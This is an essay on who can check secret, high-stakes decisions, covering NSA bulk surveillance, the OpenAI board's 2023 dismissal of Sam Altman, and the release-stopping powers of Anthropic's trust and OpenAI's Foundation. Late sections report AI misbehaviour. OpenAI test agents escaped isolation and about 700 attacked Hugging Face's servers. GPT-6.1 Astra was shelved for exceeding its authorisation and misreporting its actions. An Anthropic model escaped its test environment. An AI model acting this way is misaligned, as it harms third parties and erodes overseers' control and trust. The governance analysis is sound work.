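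In 1978 Congress openly authorised secret warrants against individual suspects, which is close to what Thompson and Mokrosinska ask for. It never knowingly gave the same approval to bulk collection. The board's majority rejected the argument that Congress had approved the programme by renewing Section 215, partly because voters can't hold politicians responsible for an interpretation of the law they don't know about.

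On paper, the programme had the strongest outside check of any case so far. Independent judges had to approve it every three months and could have ended it at any time, but they depended on the government for their facts and, until 2015, for nearly all their legal arguments. The overseers who objected had no power to stop it. Rockefeller, who put his doubts in an envelope, and Wyden, who could only hint at his, knew some or all of the details, but neither could argue before the court.

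The court's detailed orders later let the public reconstruct much of what had happened, but the court set no date for releasing them and for seven years left out the legal reasoning. Section 215's expiry date worked better. It did little good while most members of Congress didn't understand what they were renewing, but in 2015 it forced them to decide. Such dates still give Congress leverage. By July 2026 senators had let a surveillance power lapse because they distrusted the acting intelligence director, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Jay Clayton confirmation as DNI could pave way for extension* (2026).

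Congress could and did reverse the programme, and voters could replace both Congress and the president. The weakness is that the president can remove the overseers, who investigate the president's own agencies. Someone needs that power, because a board that nobody could dismiss would itself be unaccountable. Congress could instead reserve it for a court or for a vote of both parties' leaders, if the Supreme Court's ruling in *Slaughter* leaves room for that.

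## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave the public one vague reason. Four days later the board agreed to take him back, and three of the four lost their seats. OpenAI's directors had plenty of formal power, unlike some overseers of American surveillance, who had known secrets but had little power to act on them. However, the directors knew less than they needed to and told almost nobody what they did know.

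The board ran a charity, which controlled the company that made ChatGPT. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who became a director in 2018, testified that she had expected this structure to help OpenAI resist pressure from investors. The Mendocino Voice (2026) also reports that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. Schizer was a paid witness for Altman's opponent, but OpenAI's own review also found that the board had the power to dismiss Altman, so the dispute is about how the board used that power.

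Much of the evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and others had abandoned the charity's mission to enrich themselves. The trial in Oakland, California, produced sworn testimony from Altman and three of the four directors who had removed him. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that Musk planned to appeal. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), and it wasn't asked whether the directors had been right about Altman, so the conflicting accounts of the dismissal remain unresolved.

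### What the directors didn't know

The directors had trouble finding out what their own organisation was doing. Helen Toner, one of the four, testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. She had told the same story in an earlier interview, reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). She said she wasn't surprised, as "I was used to the board not being very informed about things", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She concluded that Altman had little interest in helping the board to oversee him. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, agreed with Toner on this point about the launch, saying the entire board had expressed extreme concern, though Zilis has four children with Musk and is hardly a neutral witness.

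The directors also found out by chance about Altman's role in OpenAI's startup investment fund. Guests at a dinner asked Adam D'Angelo, a director who ran Quora, how the fund worked. He emailed his colleagues to find out, and they learned that Altman owned it. Toner explains in deposition extracts published in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) that this troubled them because Altman was supposed to be an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Altman testified that he never received money from the fund and had held the position temporarily to avoid tax problems, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026).

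By then Altman and some of the directors were struggling over who should sit on the board. In April 2023 Altman suggested that D'Angelo step down, citing a conflict of interest because Quora sold a product that used AI models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner thought this was an excuse to remove a director who had begun to take oversight more seriously. The board also considered adding an AI safety expert, but Altman generally proposed people with a background in commercial startups, and the directors deadlocked.

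### Four votes out of six

Several directors left in 2023, leaving a board of six: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. This gave Sutskever an opportunity to replace Altman. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, he says he had considered doing so for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

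In autumn 2023, Ilya Sutskever took his complaints to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, who asked him for supporting evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting his executives against each other. He used a disappearing email because he was afraid the memo would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make" the discussions about his removal "disappear". Sutskever also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

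His fear was reasonable, because four is the smallest majority of six, and if Altman had won over any one of the four, the vote would have been tied. The majority was also fragile. Toner had recently published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic, and Sutskever had at one point supported removing her from the board. McCauley testified that Altman had falsely claimed she also wanted Toner to leave.

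The directors also had a source to protect. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who worked for Altman. One section of the memo accused Altman of "subtle retaliation" after she gave him critical feedback. If he had seen the evidence, he could easily have worked out who supplied it.

But because the group acted in secret, it tested its evidence poorly. The memo repeated a claim about why Altman had left his previous job. Murati said she had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Sutskever also accused Altman of lying about what a company lawyer had said, without speaking to the lawyer. Toner acknowledged that the directors had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side or obtained their personnel files (Field and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s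 battle*).

Secrecy explains some of this, since almost any question to an executive might have warned Altman. But when OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever why he hadn't spoken to the people named in the memo, he said, "It didn't occur to me," and did not mention secrecy. He told her he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters.

Like the five directors who shared one briefing, the four relied partly on a single source, so their unanimity is less impressive than it looks. They had their own experience of the ChatGPT launch and the startup fund, but much of the new evidence that autumn came from Murati, and they did little to check it. She may well have been right. The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* reports that she repeated under oath that Altman told different people opposite things.

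### From Thursday to Tuesday

On Thursday 16 November the four directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). They told Altman in a virtual meeting the next day. He testified that they said he had not been consistently candid and refused to explain further. He told them that announcing this in a blog post was "a terrible way to execute it", and they replied that it was too late to stop.

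Brockman, whom the directors had also removed from the board, left the company in protest. McCauley later testified that the directors heard Brockman and Altman were phoning employees and describing an "evil coup". Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, had no say in the decision. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly supported Altman and offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI.

Over the weekend the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever didn't know which side had approached the other first. He remembered a call on which Dario and Daniela Amodei, who run Anthropic, were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles. He opposed the merger and thought Toner was the director who most favoured it. Toner told the court it was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". The talks soon ended.

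The directors talked to Altman about coming back, but on Sunday night they replaced Murati with an outsider, Emmett Shear. Employees then signed a letter threatening to join Altman at Microsoft. Field reports more than 750 signatures, while Good Morning America reports that nearly all of OpenAI's 800 employees signed. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too. He testified that he had changed sides because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed.

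On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. When it announced the new board, OpenAI said Microsoft would have a non-voting observer.

### Was there a safety alarm?

Toner testified that the dismissal had no single cause but followed "a pattern of behavior", which concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Fortune, 2026). The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, also found that the cause was a loss of trust. The directors' silence had led many people to guess that they had discovered something frightening in OpenAI's laboratories. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, WilmerHale specifically ruled out concerns about product safety or security,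 the pace of development and the company's finances.

Safety was still part of the story. In McCauley's deposition, a lawyer listed six alleged failings by Altman, and she agreed that each had contributed to the decision or made the directors' concerns worse:

- He dragged his feet over adding a safety expert to the board.
- He said that an internal safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.
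- He did not tell directors about a test of GPT-4 in India that had gone ahead without a joint safety review.
- He did not tell them before releasing ChatGPT.
- He falsely claimed that McCauley thought Toner should leave.
- He falsely claimed that company lawyers had said a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a safety review.

Three of the six are about safety reviews, but none of those three involves a model that the directors believed to be dangerous, so they need not contradict WilmerHale's finding. The directors worried that when a dangerous model did arrive, they would have to rely on Altman's word about whether anyone had checked it. That is a problem of trust, though a board with a duty to humanity would understandably take it more seriously than an ordinary company's board would. McCauley testified that the stakes for AI safety were about to become much higher.

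Some of the safety evidence was also weak. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through a safety review, or whether Altman had opposed one. He had believed what Murati told him. Murati said her concerns about Altman were "completely management related".

During the weekend Murati texted Altman that the directors didn't care if everyone resigned, so long as his "hand" was not on AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work). If she reported their views fairly, they were thinking about a future danger as well as past dishonesty. But this is one executive's summary in the middle of a crisis, and it doesn't show that they had discovered a new danger.

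### What silence cost the directors

Before the vote, secrecy stopped Altman from lobbying against his dismissal. That reason for secrecy no longer applied once the directors dismissed him on Friday. They still had to protect Murati and Sutskever, and may have feared that Altman would sue them if they accused him of lying.

Neither concern required the directors to say so little. They could have told the public that they had learned of ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman had not disclosed his role in the startup fund, without revealing anything Murati had told them. On Sunday they went slightly further, saying that his lack of transparency had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". But they still gave no example, and by then most of the staff were turning against them.

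Sutskever said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, which was a serious misjudgement. The employees knew Altman, had prospered under him, and could see executives and other technology leaders supporting him. Most of them probably hardly knew the directors, who were making an accusation without evidence. In their letter, the employees complained about the process and said it had put OpenAI's work and mission at risk.

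Murati could have helped the directors by saying publicly that she shared their concerns. According to Toner, Murati didn't want to stay on as interim chief executive unless the board could make its decision look legitimate, but Toner thought only Murati could do this. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, Toner said, and "she didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati blamed the board, which she said "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Murati and the board each seem to have expected the other to persuade the staff.

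Microsoft had even less reason to be patient. The directors had not asked for its views, and the company could protect its investment by hiring the people who had built the technology. Nadella testified that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new competitor. His job offer meant that employees could threaten to leave without worrying much about finding other work.

A full explanation might not have saved the directors. Murati told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" for removing him, and she had supplied some of those reasons herself. She still put her name first on the letter. According to a trial report on Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed because she feared that the staff would otherwise move to Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. More information about Altman's honesty would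 not have removed that fear.

Many employees also had a strong financial reason to want the crisis to end quickly, whatever they thought of the directors' case. When Microsoft was considering hiring the whole staff, Lightcap estimated that paying employees for their OpenAI shares would cost $25 billion without Sutskever's holding, or $29 billion with it. Divided equally among 750 people, $25 billion is about $33 million each, though the real holdings were certainly unequal.

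If the directors had explained their reasons on Friday, they might at least have gained time. Some employees would have wanted to hear Altman's answers before signing anything, and journalists would have had specific claims to check. Instead, the directors dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, and asked nearly 800 people to trust that decision without the details.

### A review the public can't read

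Altman's return came with a promise of an independent review. On 8 December 2023 a committee of two new directors, Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale, which examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 the committee published a summary a few paragraphs long, but OpenAI has not published the full report.

The summary criticises the old board for acting quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning important people and without letting Altman answer its concerns. It also says that the directors acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This means only that they didn't have to fire him, and leaves open whether firing him was a good idea. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, goes too far in taking it to mean that they should not have fired him.

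Taylor told reporters on a call that the review had concluded the old directors "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). This finding, the most favourable to them, does not appear in the summary.

The summary also doesn't settle whether Altman had misled the board. It says that the directors' original statement accurately gave their reasons, so WilmerHale believed they were sincere, but it doesn't say whether they were correct. Gerut notes that it doesn't explain what caused the loss of trust either. Readers therefore can't tell who was mainly to blame for the breakdown.

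There were respectable reasons to keep the report private. Witnesses who still worked for Altman might have said less if they had expected him to read it. But OpenAI could have removed names and published the findings on each alleged false statement. Zilis testified that her greatest concern about the affair was that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

The committee's independence is also open to question. Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back, and they would have faced another crisis if the review had gone badly for him. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had earlier suggested him as a director and Taylor had apparently mentioned their long acquaintance as a possible conflict. Sutskever, who had less reason than most to flatter the new board, said he knew of nothing that cast doubt on either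 man's independence. Without the report, outsiders can judge the review by little except the reputations of the people who commissioned it.

### Bad secrecy or bad judgement?

The directors' defenders can argue that the board did its job but undermined the dismissal by explaining it badly. A board can't supervise a chief executive it can't believe, and Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati have all since described under oath why they distrusted Altman. Murati said that the problems continued after his return. Altman denied trying to deceive anyone and regretted what he called misunderstandings. But four people who later disagreed bitterly about the dismissal are unlikely to have all imagined the same fault in him.

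Critics say the board was a small group that answered to nobody and badly overestimated its own judgement. The directors relied on second-hand claims, refused to tell Altman what he had done, and within days considered handing OpenAI to a competitor that one of them had recently praised. Sutskever, who started the process, called it rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience.

That weekend, executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be contrary to its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission, a remark critics often cite. A board that would never let its company fail could not honestly claim to put humanity first, even if her reply sounds reckless. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right.

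November 2023 was a poor time to apply the principle. If OpenAI had collapsed, most of its staff would have gone to Microsoft and built much the same technology under a board with no special duty to humanity. The directors would have lost their control over the technology without making anyone safer. They also had no evidence of an immediate danger that could justify that loss.

The evidence gives more support to the directors' decision to act than to the way they acted. They had good grounds to investigate Altman and to start in secret. But once they had four votes, they could have suspended him, told the public about the incidents they had witnessed themselves, and hired a law firm to investigate the others. OpenAI commissioned such an inquiry three weeks after the dismissal, under a different board. Employees might also have revolted against a suspension, but it would have been harder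 to call it a coup if the directors had promised Altman a hearing and a date for a decision.

The seven directors should remember this if they ever find that their chief executive has hidden a dangerous test result. They could reasonably keep their inquiry secret from him for a few days, but they would need to check the evidence and write an explanation for the staff before announcing anything.

### The six tests

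The directors probably needed secrecy to remove Altman, but it is less clear that they needed to remove him abruptly to reduce any danger, since no dangerous model was about to be released. After the announcement, they had a reason to hide their sources, but not to withhold every example of the conduct they objected to.

The directors had the legal authority to dismiss a chief executive, and anyone who worked for OpenAI or invested in it could have known this. But no public body had approved how they used that authority, and their claim to act for humanity came from a charter that OpenAI had written for itself. This might not matter for an ordinary dismissal, but it matters more when directors believe their choice affects who will control a technology that could endanger everyone.

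The board had advisers, but no outsider could examine the evidence and stop the dismissal beforehand. Employees and Microsoft got the decision reversed afterwards, but they had hardly seen the evidence for it, and both had money at stake. In the surveillance case, by contrast, Senator Rockefeller knew about a secret programme but could do little about it.

The directors kept Altman and Brockman, the two obvious objectors, out of their discussions. Altman could not fairly vote on his own dismissal, but he could have answered the allegations before the others voted. The directors could also have asked one of their advisers to argue his side using the memo, but there is no sign that anyone did so.

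Sutskever sent his memo in a message designed to disappear, and it survived only because someone kept a copy. The public has since read parts of it, along with emails, texts and depositions, mainly because of Musk's lawsuit, which he lost because he filed it too late. WilmerHale's report still has no release date.

The dismissal was easy to reverse, and most of the directors responsible for it soon lost their seats. Employees and an investor forced them out, and voters, regulators and courts had no part in it. Those directors had been the only people with the legal power to remove Altman, and any later board that considers dismissing him will know what happened to them. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

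## Who can stop a release at Anthropic and OpenAI today

The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 had the legal power to do so, but they lost control of the company within days. OpenAI and Anthropic both now give some power to people who are supposed to put humanity ahead of profit. At OpenAI, a charity's safety committee can stop the release of an AI model. At Anthropic, a trust chooses most of the directors, who could stop a release.

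### Anthropic's five kinds of stock

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose charter commits it to building advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good. It listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed that October, describes an unusual division of votes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
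| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it |

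The Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees and elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The seven co-founders control the election of the other three through their Class F share. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if a majority of the co-founders can't agree how to use the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the number of co-founders in the company that holds it has been below three for 90 days.

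Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, remains of the original five. The other trustees are now former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. Trustees own no Anthropic stock, and the company pays them only for their time, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*.

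The fifth seat was still empty in late October. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, had left it in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Trustees who can move straight into a senior job at the company have a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, though nothing suggests that Cuéllar went easy on the company as a trustee.

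### Who would halt a model at Anthropic?

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust chose both. The full board could order executives to hold back a model.

It is less clear when anyone has to ask the board about a release. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) found that Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he could not recall any explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the directors. In practice the chief executive, Dario Amodei, presumably decides first.

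The trust is less directly involved in the decision. Anthropic (2026) describes it as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. Anthropic must notify the trust of certain actions that could significantly change the company, and trustees advise executives on major decisions about AI's risks. The trust also receives regular safety briefings and can request an outside review of the company's risk reports.

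Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions, but the powers Anthropic describes are mostly indirect. Trustees could press the directors to halt a release and replace any who refused. They would have to learn of the danger in time, agree among themselves and find replacements, perhaps within a few days. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions, and that the board would make the important ones.

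The trust may not have a majority at every board meeting, even though it can elect most of the directors. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board. By 7 October one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

Suppose the seven directors with the dangerous model worked under these rules and one of the trust's seats was empty. If the trust's three remaining directors voted to shelve the model and the other three voted to release it, the chief executive would break the tie under the charter that Anthropic had before it listed. The trust can prevent this by filling its seats promptly, but a danger might arise before it finds a new director.

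### Who can overrule the trust?

Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' agreement, though it expected to make most changes with their agreement. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic said it allowed such changes because the trust was an experiment and might turn out to be badly designed.

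The prospectus has shifted attention from outside investors to insiders. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over after that.

Founders and employees understand the models better than most investors do, so they may be better judges of when the trust is wrong. But they would also lose a lot of money if Anthropic stopped selling its best model. Each co-founder owns about 240 million shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their stock. Each co-founder's other 20% would still be worth roughly $4 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported in October.

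### OpenAI's charity and its veto

OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The charity that controls it, the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26% of the company and holds special stock that gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed to get the state to accept the restructuring, describes these powers. The Foundation has no stockholders, so its board fills its own vacancies.

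Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a new model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, as chief executive, or a designated alternate then decides whether it is safe enough to release. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes or halt the release, even if the model is within the company's own risk limits.

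The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he must receive any safety information its directors receive. The company must also supply the staff, research and technology that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the company and the Foundation disagree about how much that is, the Foundation's board decides.

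In principle, this addresses much of what led to OpenAI's 2023 board crisis, such as directors learning of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. But Kolter is guaranteed mostly the information that the company's directors receive. If executives withhold a bad test result from the board, he may not learn of it either.

The Foundation's full board could weaken the committee, whose powers it granted in a written resolution in September 2024. Most of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. The Foundation's board could presumably replace Kolter with someone more compliant. Abolishing the committee's veto would be harder, because OpenAI has promised California that the committee will keep it, and the Foundation must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

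### A committee that may hear too late

When OpenAI announced the agreement, the Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett told KPBS (2025) that the agreement envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee. The campaign group Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the resources for that role. The committee's members work part-time, and the group found no public evidence that they have their own staff. OpenAI has not published the contract that establishes the veto, or said which decisions count as "safety and security".

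Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". That is an odd description of a charity whose committee can overrule the chief executive, but Taylor was answering a question about whether the Foundation had safety researchers, so he may not have meant to play down its veto.

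OpenAI's own rules were also out of date, as by September 2026 it had not updated its Preparedness Framework for 17 months. The framework specified no safeguards for models that reached its highest level of danger, "critical", because OpenAI had planned to write them later, before any model reached that level. In August OpenAI decided provisionally that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. It slowed Astra's training and promised to update the framework, but had to work out the safeguards in a hurry.

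An accident that summer showed that a veto over releases can come too late. OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 then attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After the attack in July, the company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

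The agents did this damage before anyone had to decide whether to release them. The committee's remit covers development as well as release, but outsiders don't know whether anyone told it about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation. Anthropic and Meta have had similar accidents, in which their models got into other organisations' systems after staff mistakenly failed to isolate the models properly. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's accident the most serious.

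### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to the explanation quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it kept to what it was authorised to do, and the other tested how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

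It is not publicly clear who made the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or his alternate would normally have made it, and Kolter's committee could have stopped the release if either had approved it. Jain explained the result but may not have decided it. It is also unclear whether the committee took part, whether anyone argued for release, or whether OpenAI kept using the model internally.

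The public learned what OpenAI had decided and roughly why, but knows less about the two formal delays in Kolter's testimony. According to Reuters, the news came out through a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. It did not come through regular disclosure, so outsiders can't assume they will hear about the next model OpenAI shelves. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing releases. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same month.

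The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes delay a valuable product because of safety tests. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do in a harder case, where customers loved a model and only the testers feared it. Customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold this one back. The same may be true of a model that Anthropic once withheld after it escaped its test environment, an episode Stan mentions.

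### Google's unnamed ethics board

When Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an AI ethics board, but it did not make the members public. The board was a shallow secret, since outsiders knew that Google had promised it. However, they could not judge whether the members were independent or ask them whether the board had ever objected to anything. Anthropic and OpenAI name their trustees and directors, so journalists at least know whom to ask.

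### Guardians and ice cream

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School worry that people like these trustees and directors have too much power. They call them "self-appointed mission guardians". Such guardians decide how much profit a company should give up for its mission, yet investors can't easily remove them. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) summarises their argument.

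Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to give it an independent board to protect its social mission. The board largely chose its own members. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-controlled territories. Several US state pension funds sold their investments in Unilever, and Fried and Reiter think the dispute contributed to billions of dollars in lost market value. Unilever then transferred the rights to sell the ice cream there, so sales continued and the board failed to achieve its aim.

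Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors nearly did the same in 2023. Dismissing Altman threatened investors with large losses, and several prominent safety researchers later left the company. They see less danger at Anthropic, because a supermajority of investors could use what they call a "kill switch" to remove the guardians. They accept that this might make the guardians less effective at protecting safety.

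Their argument is a useful warning that guardians can harm their own cause, but it gives weak support to control by investors. Investors receive most of the profit from a risky release and suffer only a small part of the harm. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a model would add $50 billion to the value of a $1.5 trillion company, with one chance in 1,000 of a disaster that would kill a million people and make the company worthless. The investors' expected loss from the disaster is

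0.001 × $1.5 trillion = $1.5 billion.

The release is an excellent bet for them, even though the expected number of deaths is 1,000. A guardian who blocked it would cost them a lot of money but would be doing the job properly.

Fried and Reiter wrote before Anthropic went public. Public stockholders now have less than half of the general vote, so they would probably need the founders' help to use any kill switch. This better protects the trust from impatient investors, but it doesn't address Fried and Reiter's complaint that guardians answer to too few people.

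### Is the trust too weak?

Other critics worry instead that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has too little power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post written before the trust had elected a majority of the board, argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could act against stockholders' wishes. It relied partly on *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), in which the trust's legal designers wrote that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust, and that the company and some groups of long-term stockholders could enforce its terms.

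A later post, *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, was more reassuring. It tentatively concluded from the company's charter that Anthropic could not take away the powers of the trust's share while the share existed, and that only the trust could convert it into something else. In October 2026 loops found much the same in a newer version of the charter. If these readings are right, any way for stockholders to override the trust would have to be in the separate trust agreement, which was not public. The charter's protections would be of little use if that agreement let stockholders rewrite the trust.

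The trust has chosen directors, but there is no publicly known case of it blocking something Anthropic's executives wanted. This record doesn't settle the argument, because the trustees may have agreed with the executives, persuaded them in private, or known that they would lose a fight. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and none of the four current trustees made their career in AI safety.

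### Directors with two jobs

Ellen Aprill, a retired tax law professor at Loyola Law School, thinks OpenAI's 2025 agreement is stronger than earlier proposals, under which the Foundation would mainly have given out grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that, because many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

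The Foundation would have a financial interest even if none of its directors sat on the company's board. In September, Not For Private Gain valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, and the Foundation's grants depend on that money. If its committee halted the release of a very profitable model, the Foundation would have less to spend on curing diseases, so a director could sincerely believe that releasing the model was the charitable choice.

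OpenAI can reply that directors who sit on both boards know more about the company, which matters after 2023. It also reduced the overlap in September 2026, when the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees. He observes the company's board meetings but has no vote there. His appointment gives the Foundation a second director who isn't on the company's board, as California and Delaware had required, but he and Kolter are still heavily outnumbered by directors who sit on both.

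Aprill's other complaint, which is harder for either company to answer, is that outsiders can hardly tell how well such a company is governed because it does not have to publish much. OpenAI must report every year on progress towards its mission, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to state when and how the safety committee used its powers. Anthropic, now that it is listed, must publish regular reports for investors, but these are more likely to explain its finances than an argument about whether to release a model.

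### Who could go to court for humanity?

Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, compares Anthropic and OpenAI with Google, which has an ordinary corporate structure. She finds that all three end up putting money before mission when the two conflict, because AI is so expensive that they constantly need investors. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that this conclusion is too sweeping, but she is right to ask who can enforce the companies' missions.

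The attorneys general of California and Delaware are the main people who can stop a release at OpenAI. The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission. That attorney general can also hire experts at the Foundation's expense, hold quarterly meetings with senior staff, and take disputes to a court in San Francisco. OpenAI can't end its agreement with California's attorney general by itself. The Delaware Department of Justice must also receive advance notice of significant changes in governance.

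These rights do more to protect OpenAI's structure than to protect people from a particular model. The agreement doesn't require OpenAI to tell the attorney general before it releases something dangerous, so they might first discuss it at a quarterly meeting weeks after the release. The attorney general also relied on information that OpenAI supplied.

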